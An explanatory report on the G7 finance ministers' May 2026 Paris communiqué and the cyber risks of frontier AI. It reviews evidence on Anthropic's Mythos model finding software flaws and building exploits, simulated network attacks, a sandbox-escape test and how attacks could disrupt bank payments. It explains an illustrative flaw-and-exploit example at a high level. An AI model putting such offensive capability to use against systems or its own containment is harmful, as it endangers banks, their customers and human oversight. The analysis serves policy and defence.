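# The G7 finance ministers' May 2026 Paris communiqué and the cyber risks of frontier AI

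## Who are the G7 finance ministers, and what can their statements do?

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of rich democracies, met in Paris on 18 and 19 May 2026. At the end of the meeting, the G7 (2026) issued a joint statement, or communiqué, which has no legal force. In it, the ministers and governors announced additional work by a standing group of officials, the G7 Cyber Expert Group, on the cybersecurity risks of artificial intelligence. They cited "the recent developments regarding frontier AI models", meaning the most capable general AI models of the day. The communiqué doesn't name any model or company, but Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, mentioned Mythos to reporters that evening, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). Mythos is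 a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had first shown it in April, only weeks before the meeting.

### The G7 and its finance track

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of these governments first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to discuss the oil crisis and the world economy. Canada joined a year later. The seven countries produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

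Despite that weight, the G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and provides the resources. France held the presidency in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027, which matters here because the AI models that worried the ministers come from American companies. Work can lapse if the next host has no interest in it, but cybersecurity has been a G7 priority since 2015, according to the Banque de France, the French central bank.

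Most of the year's G7 work happens below the level of presidents and prime ministers. France divided it into seven ministerial tracks, with almost 60 working groups of officials. The finance track, the oldest, brings together finance ministers and central bank governors. A finance minister belongs to a government and can propose budgets, taxes and laws. A central bank governor runs a bank that sets interest rates independently of that government and, in several countries, also supervises other banks. No minister can promise what an independent central bank will do, so it helps that the governors are also parties to the communiqué.

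The G7 finance track met online in January, in Washington in April and in Paris in May, ahead of the leaders' summit scheduled for 15 to 17 June at Evian, on Lake Geneva. The French finance ministry's press kit, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026), describes Paris as the place where finance ministers would "bring their positions into alignment". Technical experts and the ministers' deputies do the detailed work before and after such a meeting, and the leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, prepare the summit. Katayama told reporters that finance meetings "play a central role in shaping the Leaders' Communiqué". The Evian summit was therefore the obvious place to take up anything the ministers left unfinished in Paris.

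### Who was in Paris, and what else was on the table

Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, and François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France, co-chaired the finance track. The French finance ministry announced the following participants for the members.

| Member | Finance ministry or equivalent | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne | Tiff Macklem |
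| France | Roland Lescure | François Villeroy de Galhau |
| Germany | Lars Klingbeil | Joachim Nagel |
| Italy | Giancarlo Giorgetti | Fabio Panetta |
| Japan | Satsuki Katayama | Kazuo Ueda |
| United Kingdom | Rachel Reeves | Andrew Bailey |
| United States | Scott Bessent | Philip Jefferson (vice chair) |
| European Union | Valdis Dombrovskis (European Commission), Kyriakos Pierrakakis (Eurogroup) | Christine Lagarde |

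Bailey was also chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) attended, and Ukraine's finance minister joined for part of the talks. France also invited ministers from Qatar, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea took part as partner countries.

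Two communiqués are dated 19 May because partner countries also attended. The G7 members issued one by themselves, and it contains everything they agreed about cyber risk and AI. The other, which the G7 (2026) issued after consulting the four partner countries, covers the war in the Middle East, inflation and trade imbalances, but not AI. Anyone searching for "the G7 finance communiqué" of that date can easily find the wrong one.

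The war with Iran dominated the two-day meeting. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. On the first day of the meeting, oil stood above $111 a barrel and G7 governments' borrowing costs were at their highest in decades, Semafor reported. The yield on Japan's 30-year bonds, which is the annual return investors demand for lending to the government, rose from 3.72 percent on 7 May to 4.17 percent on the Tuesday, according to Axios' *G7 finance chiefs talk "balanced growth" amid global strain*. When asked whether bond markets were collapsing, Lescure said they were "undergoing a correction" (Yamazaki, Martinez and Smout, 2026, *G7 finance chiefs seek to look through bond volatility*).

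The ministers also disagreed about trade. France had made "global imbalances" the main theme of its presidency. Lescure argued that China consumes too little, the United States consumes too much and Europe invests too little, and that the resulting friction could end in a financial shock. Bessent preferred to talk about cheap Chinese exports. French officials told Reuters (2026) beforehand that it would be a success just to agree that each side bore some responsibility. US tariffs were another source of tension. TRT World's *G7 finance chiefs vow coordinated response to 'heightened risks'* (2026) quotes Lescure describing the discussions afterwards as "frank, sometimes difficult".

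In the printed programme, AI shared a 90-minute session on the Monday afternoon with financial stability in general and extreme weather. It may have taken up more time than that. In Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama said that ministers and governors had discussed it in depth over a closed-door lunch. The organisers had set that day's lunch aside for global imbalances. She gave few details because the lunch took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

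Of the 31 numbered paragraphs in the members' communiqué, seven concern Ukraine and four concern critical minerals. One deals with cyber risk, including the risk from frontier AI, and another with AI's wider effects on finance and employment. Press coverage of AI varied with the audience. Yamazaki and colleagues did not mention AI in their Reuters report on the first day, and neither did Martinez, Lawder and Thomas (2026) in *G7 finance ministers urge action on economic imbalances, some point to China* on the second. The Japanese agency Jiji Press mentioned AI near the top of its first-day report, *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026).

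### What a communiqué can and cannot do

A communiqué is a text that all members accept at the end of a meeting. It states their views and intentions. No court enforces it and no parliament ratifies it.

A communiqué most directly affects the officials who work for its signatories. In the Paris text, the ministers and governors committed to holding a workshop on private credit (lending by investment funds and others outside the banks) in the second half of 2026, and they scheduled an update of a G7 "AI dashboard" for November. Officials tend to carry out instructions like these because they answer to the people who agreed the text. The passage on frontier AI is also an instruction of this kind. It concerns what the Cyber Expert Group will do, and the ministers addressed none of it to AI companies.

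Communiqués can also start work that later gains legal force elsewhere. The French foreign ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and now reaches more than 200 jurisdictions through its regional bodies. The ministry also counts among the G7's results the 2021 agreement on international taxation, which included a minimum tax on large multinational companies. Companies owed nothing under that agreement until individual countries passed their own laws, and five years later, in Paris, the ministers were still writing about its implementation. A G7 text on cybersecurity would also depend on national authorities. If the Cyber Expert Group recommends a practice, a bank has to follow it only once its own supervisor requires it. Supervisors are closely connected to the G7 meetings, since some of the governors in Paris run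 institutions that oversee banks.

Nothing the finance ministers sign can oblige an AI company such as Anthropic to share a model, withhold it or test it in a certain way. Only a government with jurisdiction over the company could do that, under its own law.

A communiqué also does not bind the governments that agree to it, as the Paris meeting showed. The United States had let a sanctions waiver for Russian seaborne oil lapse on 16 May. On the Monday evening, after the first day of talks, it announced that it was giving buyers another 30 days. On the Tuesday the G7 published a text reaffirming its "unwavering commitment to continue to impose severe costs on Russia". Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, acknowledged to reporters that the members were "not always 100% aligned on everything". Strictly speaking, Washington broke no promise, because on energy the ministers had undertaken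 only to "continue to consider" additional pressure, the kind of wording that often allows every member to sign.

Observers disagree about how much such statements matter. The German government holds, in its health ministry's *The Group of Seven*, that G7 decisions are not legally binding but carry considerable political weight, because other countries and international organisations look to them. Critics cited by CFR complain of poor follow-through. John Kirton of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which tracks whether members keep their word, treats leaders' commitments as politically binding. His *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance* (2026) includes a named body to do the work and a precise deadline among the features that suggest later compliance. The Paris passage on frontier AI has the named body but no deadline. The date that appeared in the press, the June summit,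 comes from elsewhere. Katayama said on 18 May that the ministers had agreed to develop further concrete measures "toward the Summit in Evian", and Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported the next day that specific countermeasures would come before the summit.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The French finance ministry wrote in its press kit that recent frontier models pointed to a possible "huge leap in capabilities to exploit cyber vulnerabilities".

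A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear. Katayama's examples in May were Mythos, a forthcoming OpenAI model and a new version of Google's Gemini. General models write, reason and program across many subjects, and finding software flaws is one of their abilities.

A hypothetical bank whose customers read their account statements on its website can illustrate the security terms. A web server, the program that answers requests from customers' browsers, fetches each statement by its number. When someone requests statement 1042, the server checks that they have logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the statement belongs to them. Any logged-in customer can therefore read a stranger's statement by changing the number in the address bar to 1043.

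The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It does no harm by itself and may go unnoticed for years. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. Here, the exploit could be a short program that logs in with an ordinary account, requests every statement from number 1 upwards and saves them all. This flaw is very simple, so writing the exploit would take a few minutes. For more serious flaws, which can let an outsider run commands on the server, an expert may need days or weeks to develop a reliable exploit.

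A patch is the software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a few lines that check whether the person asking for a statement is its owner. Until the server's maker has fixed the flaw, whether or not it knows about it, the flaw is a zero-day. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it. Until there is a patch to install, the bank can only watch for odd behaviour or take the statements page offline.

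A finished patch protects only the servers on which somebody has installed it. In Paris, Katayama urged "the prompt application of patches" and access to the frontier models for like-minded countries. The two measures are related because a bank's security team and a thief search for the missing check in much the same way, by reading the code and trying odd requests, and a model that speeds up the search helps whichever of them uses it.

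## What could Claude Mythos do in April 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, on 7 April 2026. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

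Most of the April evidence comes from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how the company's researchers used the model and what it found. Anthropic also published a system card, a document on the model's tests and risks, which includes scores on standard hacking tests. The main independent source is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

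Accounts of Mythos often conflate three abilities: finding a flaw, building a working exploit, and carrying an attack through a defended network. At the hypothetical bank with the faulty statements page, the third would mean getting from the web server to the rest of the bank, perhaps to its payment system, despite alarms and security staff. There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance in building exploits. People still argue about how much it added in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reported a test on a network with active defenders.

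### How the model searches for flaws

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. The model read the code and guessed where it might go wrong, for example where the program uses a number supplied by an outside user without checking it. It then ran the program to test the guess, and dropped or refined the guess depending on the result. After many rounds, it either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration that other people could repeat.

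Running the program matters because a language model can easily produce a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. A standard checking tool detects these errors mechanically, which leaves little room for false alarms. The bank's missing check is instead a logic flaw, and the server sends the wrong statement without crashing. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, including ways to log in to web applications without a password. They gave no details because nobody had yet fixed the web flaws they had reported.

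Running many copies of the model at once makes the search much larger. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. Separate copies then take one file each, starting with the most promising, and a final copy reads the reports and filters out the trivial ones. Copies of the model can go through almost every file that matters, whereas human experts who can do this work are scarce and tend to skip code they assume somebody else has checked.

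The model also found flaws cheaply. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up one serious flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

That OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, but not steal anything from it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and expect it would be hard to exploit. The most dangerous of the published examples was a fairly simple mistake in FreeBSD, another operating system. For 17 years, a stranger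 on the internet could have used it to take complete control of any FreeBSD server that ran a common file-sharing service. The maintainers of all three projects have since fixed these flaws.

### Thousands of findings, few of them public

Anthropic claimed in April that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check almost none of them, because more than 99 percent were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues released digital fingerprints of some of their unpublished reports. These will let them prove later that they had the reports in April, but not that the reports are any good. They also had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

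An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) appeared on 22 May, three days after the Paris meeting. By then Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

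Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched only 75. The company pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some of them, already overloaded, had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

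A public ledger was available by September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The ledger listed only 202 of them as fixed, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts of fixes. Severity ratings were again a weak point. Where the ledger held both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, and still describes AI tools as very valuable for finding them.

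Most of the unfixed findings had not reached a maintainer, so the low number of fixes does not show that they are false, but it does mean that the headline totals are estimates. The outside reviews support the claim that Mythos Preview found many real flaws, but not the severity ratings. The close agreement that Anthropic reported in April, from 198 cases, did not recur in the larger samples.

### Could other models have found the same flaws?

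If cheaper models can find the same flaws, then restricting Mythos Preview protects much less than Anthropic suggested. Sceptics most often cite a test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He cut out the faulty pieces of code from FreeBSD and OpenBSD and showed them to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully and another explained it partly.

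However, finding the right piece of code is a large part of the job, and Fort had done that for the models. The OpenBSD prompt also mentioned the kind of arithmetic that was at fault, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out. That essay's author has a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with their owners' permission). The models raised false alarms too. When Fort later showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, only one correctly said every time that the flaw was gone. Three reported a flaw every time, and a maintainer would soon stop reading reports from such a model.

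Other companies then gave the models less help and got conflicting results. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. The five included Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that none of them correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. But Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports success, or at least useful progress, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on several of Anthropic's examples. Vidoc fed them the code in chunks, following a standard review procedure. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a tool that found the FreeBSD flaw with small models while scanning a whole codebase.

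The most likely explanation is that the preparation makes the difference. With a good procedure, models publicly available in April could find some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, especially the simpler FreeBSD one. Mythos Preview needed less preparation, which is still an advantage for someone who lacks the expertise to build the procedure, but a smaller one than being the only model able to find such flaws. Schneier, who is an adviser to AISLE according to the essay, goes further and denies that Mythos is any better than other models at finding flaws.

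Evidence from complete, real projects is also mixed. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. In curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of other products, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model was more advanced than the AI tools that had scanned the code before.

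Mythos Preview evidently missed some flaws in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort found 18 more, all of low or medium severity. This weakens the argument that curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, may have had few flaws left to find.

The most careful assessment of this evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the number in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free usage, and an equally large search with an older model might also have produced a surge. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models were, and that its clearer advantages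 were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. The severity figures that Garrity later took from the ledger cast some doubt on the second advantage.

### Building working exploits

The table compares Mythos Preview with the preceding model, Opus 4.6, on five tests where the jump is much easier to see. The last two come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, after university researchers had created harder tests.

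| Test | Task and number of attempts | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description; 1,507 flaws, one attempt each | 83 percent | 67 percent | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the part of the browser that runs websites' code into an exploit; 250 attempts | 181 exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | Carlini and colleagues |
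| OSS-Fuzz | Crash open-source programs as severely as possible; about 7,000 starting points, one attempt each | 10 complete takeovers | None | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code by means of a known flaw; 898 flaws, two hours each | 157 exploits | 15 exploits | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | Take control of the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome; 41 known flaws, six attempts each | Success on 21 flaws | None | Cheng and colleagues |

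The gap is narrowest on CyberGym, which requires only proof that a flaw exists, and very wide on the tests that require a working attack. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74 percent, according to Epoch AI, so that gap may be even narrower. Another standard test, Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, no longer distinguishes between strong models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used, in each of ten attempts.

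The Firefox result is less dramatic than it looks. Anthropic tested only one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally stops an attacker who has broken into a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost all of the 181 successful exploits also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

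ExploitGym also switched off some standard protections for its main comparison. ExploitBench left them on, which makes its result more convincing. Every model in that test could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly get past the engine's internal barrier. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control, on two of the 41 flaws, and it used special software that its tester had not made public. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, and the academics who designed it then checked the results and transcripts.

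Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrator control of the machine. More than half the attempts succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

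Claude Mythos could not exploit every flaw it found. It discovered flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. It also failed to exploit a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' data separate.

Sceptics mostly accept that the model was ahead at building exploits. Fort asked his small models to describe how an exploit might work, not to build one, and he writes that Mythos "genuinely separates" from the rest in devising new ways to deliver an attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

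### Attacking a whole network

After breaking into one machine, an intruder usually still has to look around, steal passwords and move to other machines to reach their target. AISI tested whether models could do this in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In separate exercises on single skills, it succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

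AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer version of Mythos than the one AISI first tested. The newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulation of a network with industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had never finished "Cooling Tower"; it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the industrial equipment. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, so AISI's first scores understate what the partners' version could do.

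Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started with network access, which an outside attacker would have to gain first. Nobody was watching for intruders, there were no defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged these limits and concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. One hint comes from Anthropic's system card, which reports that an early version tested by outside partners found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

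The results are still a concern despite these limits. The simulated networks in the partners' tests contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are all common in real organisations. AISI also found that the model got further the more computing it could use, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a determined attacker with a bigger budget might do better. The April tests provide little evidence of how the model would perform against a bank with a good security team. AISI announced that it would add active defences to its future simulations.

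### How April's results look beside later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could already use in May, completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. Mythos Preview was clearly better on ExploitBench, though, and Epoch AI puts it seven months ahead of the earlier trend, compared with about three for GPT-5.5. Some people took the equal result on "The Last Ones" as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated, since the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a wave of disasters. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run, so it was probably the better choice for many everyday security tasks.

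AISI had also been measuring the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. It is hard to say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the set had no tasks difficult enough to find its limit.

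Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5, on 9 June, three weeks after the finance ministers left Paris. In its system card, Anthropic describes it as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview in skills such as building exploits. In one test of complete attacks by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2 percent. Mythos 5.1, released later in the year, did at least as well as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own hacking tests, according to Anthropic, and clearly beat the company's newer Opus 5 on both the Firefox test and ExploitBench. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to security professionals who qualified for access, and was moving the organisations that had started with Mythos Preview in April into the same programme.

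## How could software flaws found by AI endanger the financial system?

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were in operating systems, browsers and other general software that banks also use. For such a flaw to cause a financial crisis, an attacker would have to exploit it before defenders repaired it, and the attack would have to stop something that many firms depend on. The stoppage would have to last until firms and customers started protecting themselves in ways that harmed one another. There is good evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them, but officials' accounts of the later stages are mostly inferred from outages that had other causes.

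### From a flaw to a shortage of cash

Before a bank installs a patch, it has to find out which machines run the faulty program, check that the change won't break anything and pick a quiet hour for the installation. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker repaired. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), published on 7 May, argues that attackers have the advantage because finding and exploiting a flaw can take less time than repairing it.

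Software makers now have less time to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a paper by IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), charts the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that used it, for each year since 2018. Newer IMF figures in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) show that software makers had almost no time to produce a patch before attackers struck in more than 70 percent of the cases reported so far in 2026. In 2021, the share was less than half as large, and makers typically had close to 300 days.

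These figures come from observed attacks, so they cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. The trend began years before Mythos, so the newest models cannot explain most of it. If the flaws are grouped by year of publication, the latest year will look worse than it is, because slower attacks on that year's flaws haven't happened yet.

Once inside, an intruder tries to move from the first machine to others. This took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, 65 percent less than a year earlier, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Adrian and colleagues. The bank's payments stop if the intruder then locks or deletes its systems, or if the bank disconnects them itself to keep the intruder from getting further.

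Banks pay one another by moving money between their accounts at the central bank, a step called settlement. They don't keep enough money there to cover a whole day's payments, because they rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. When a cyberattack stops one bank from sending payments, others run short. They may then hold back their own payments or refuse to lend, particularly to the bank under attack, because outsiders don't know how bad the damage is.

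Customers who can't use their cards or see their balances may doubt that their money is safe and move it elsewhere as soon as they can. Investment firms that can't wait for their money may sell bonds or shares quickly. If many sell at once, prices fall, and other holders of the same assets make losses even if they weren't attacked. The IMF's May article lists loss of confidence, disrupted payments, shortages of cash and forced sales as possible effects of an attack on several institutions at once.

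### An invented example

In this invented example, four banks in one country use the same program to send payments through the central bank. The payment day runs from 8:00 to 18:00, and each of the four normally sends €1 billion an hour and receives the same amount. Each exchanges half of this money with the other three and half with the country's remaining banks, which use different software and have €8 billion of spare cash between them.

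At 10:00 an attacker uses a flaw in the program to disable it at all four banks. The program's maker had released a patch two days earlier, but the banks were still testing it. For six hours the four banks cannot send payments, although their accounts at the central bank can still receive them. Each hour, they fail to send €4 billion of payments, while the other banks pay them €2 billion and get nothing back.

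| Time | Payments held up | Cash missing at the remaining banks |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, program fails | None | None |
| 14:00 | €16 billion | €8 billion |
| 16:00, program works again | €24 billion | €12 billion |
| 18:00, end of the payment day | €8 billion | €4 billion |

By 14:00 the remaining banks have used up their spare cash. They need another €4 billion to keep paying until 16:00, and they probably have to borrow it from the central bank, because the money they are missing is stuck at the four banks that cannot send payments. When the program works again, those four banks can send payments at three times the normal pace. They have €32 billion to send, made up of the backlog and the last two hours' ordinary payments. They send €24 billion before closing time, and the other €8 billion has to wait until morning.

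Nobody has made a loss so far, and the attacked banks had too much cash during the afternoon. But a cautious treasurer at one of the other banks could foresee the shortage and stop paying the four banks at noon, which would protect that bank but delay more payments. Customers may start moving their deposits the next day. If the four banks hold €400 billion in deposits and customers move 2 percent of it elsewhere, the banks have to find €8 billion at short notice.

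The harm depends mostly on how many banks are hit and how long the outage lasts. If only one of the four had used the program, the other banks would have been €6 billion short after six hours, and they could have covered that from their spare cash. If all four had been back after one hour, €2 billion would have been missing, and they would have cleared the backlog in half an hour.

The example also assumes that the banks' records are intact. If the attacker had changed the records, the banks wouldn't know what they owed, and the central bank couldn't easily tell which banks were safe to lend to. An outage like that could last for days.

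### How one flaw reaches many firms

Real banks share much more than one payment program. Adrian and colleagues list cloud platforms, operating systems, open-source software and the basic libraries on which other programs depend. A flaw in one of these exposes every firm that uses it, and an attacker with an automated exploit can try it on all of those firms in the same afternoon. Some firms may not know they are exposed, because the faulty library is inside a product they bought from someone else.

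An attacker can also break into a supplier and stop all its customers from operating without touching their systems. In 2023 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, hit a company that provided cloud services to American credit unions, which are member-owned banks. Sixty credit unions had outages at the same time, according to an IMF article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The OECD considers supply chains increasingly the main channel through which attacks spread, and small suppliers the weakest link.

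Shared suppliers can also fail without any attacker. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), describes the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted services across many countries in July 2024. It also describes a later failure at Google Cloud in London that interrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, an app-based bank, and affected several other financial institutions.

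Banks also depend on one another through the settlement systems that central banks run, so a failure in one of these systems can stop payments even at a bank whose own software has no flaws. The Bank of England's settlement system had a technical fault in 2023, and the euro area's TARGET services failed in February 2025. Neither was a cyberattack, but Adrian and colleagues cite both to show that a technical breakdown can disrupt core financial markets.

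Old software makes all this harder to contain. Many banks still run decades-old programs that few programmers understand, so repairs are slow and risky. Their age used to offer some protection, because few attackers knew the languages either. Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in such code. But they also note, as a mitigating factor, that AI is less effective against custom-built systems, and the IMF's May article likewise describes closed financial software as harder to attack than open-source programs. The published Mythos results don't settle the matter, because most of the examples involve open-source software, whose code the model could read.

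### What the IMF, the FSB and central banks concluded

In a paper published in June, Adrian and colleagues argue that AI endangers finance mainly through the speed and breadth of attacks, and much less through new methods of attack. The paper reviews earlier research, incident data and regulation, and does not simulate an attack. Its information about Mythos comes largely from Anthropic, so it supports the argument about banks but adds little evidence about the model. The views in the paper are its authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF's management.

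The IMF gave cyber risk more prominence in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), published on 13 October. The report named cyberattacks as one of three risks that could unsettle markets in the short term, along with a fall in the price of AI-related assets and a sharp rise in government borrowing costs. The IMF chose these risks by how likely each was to cause a shock and how badly markets might react, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

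In their summary of the October analysis, Vamvakidis and Wu write that an incident at a major bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread and cut people off from payments, trading or their deposits. *G7 Will Rehearse AI Attacks on Banks* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index, condensed the IMF's warning into a "confidence shock". The term fits the May article's argument that doubts about banks could spread further than the attack. But the IMF's most concrete cyber figure in October, on patching times, measures how quickly attackers act and does not measure how depositors or investors would behave.

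In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. The test did not simulate a cyberattack, but it suggests that more banks would be fragile if an attack came during a downturn. The OECD also warns that attacks do more damage when markets are already under stress.

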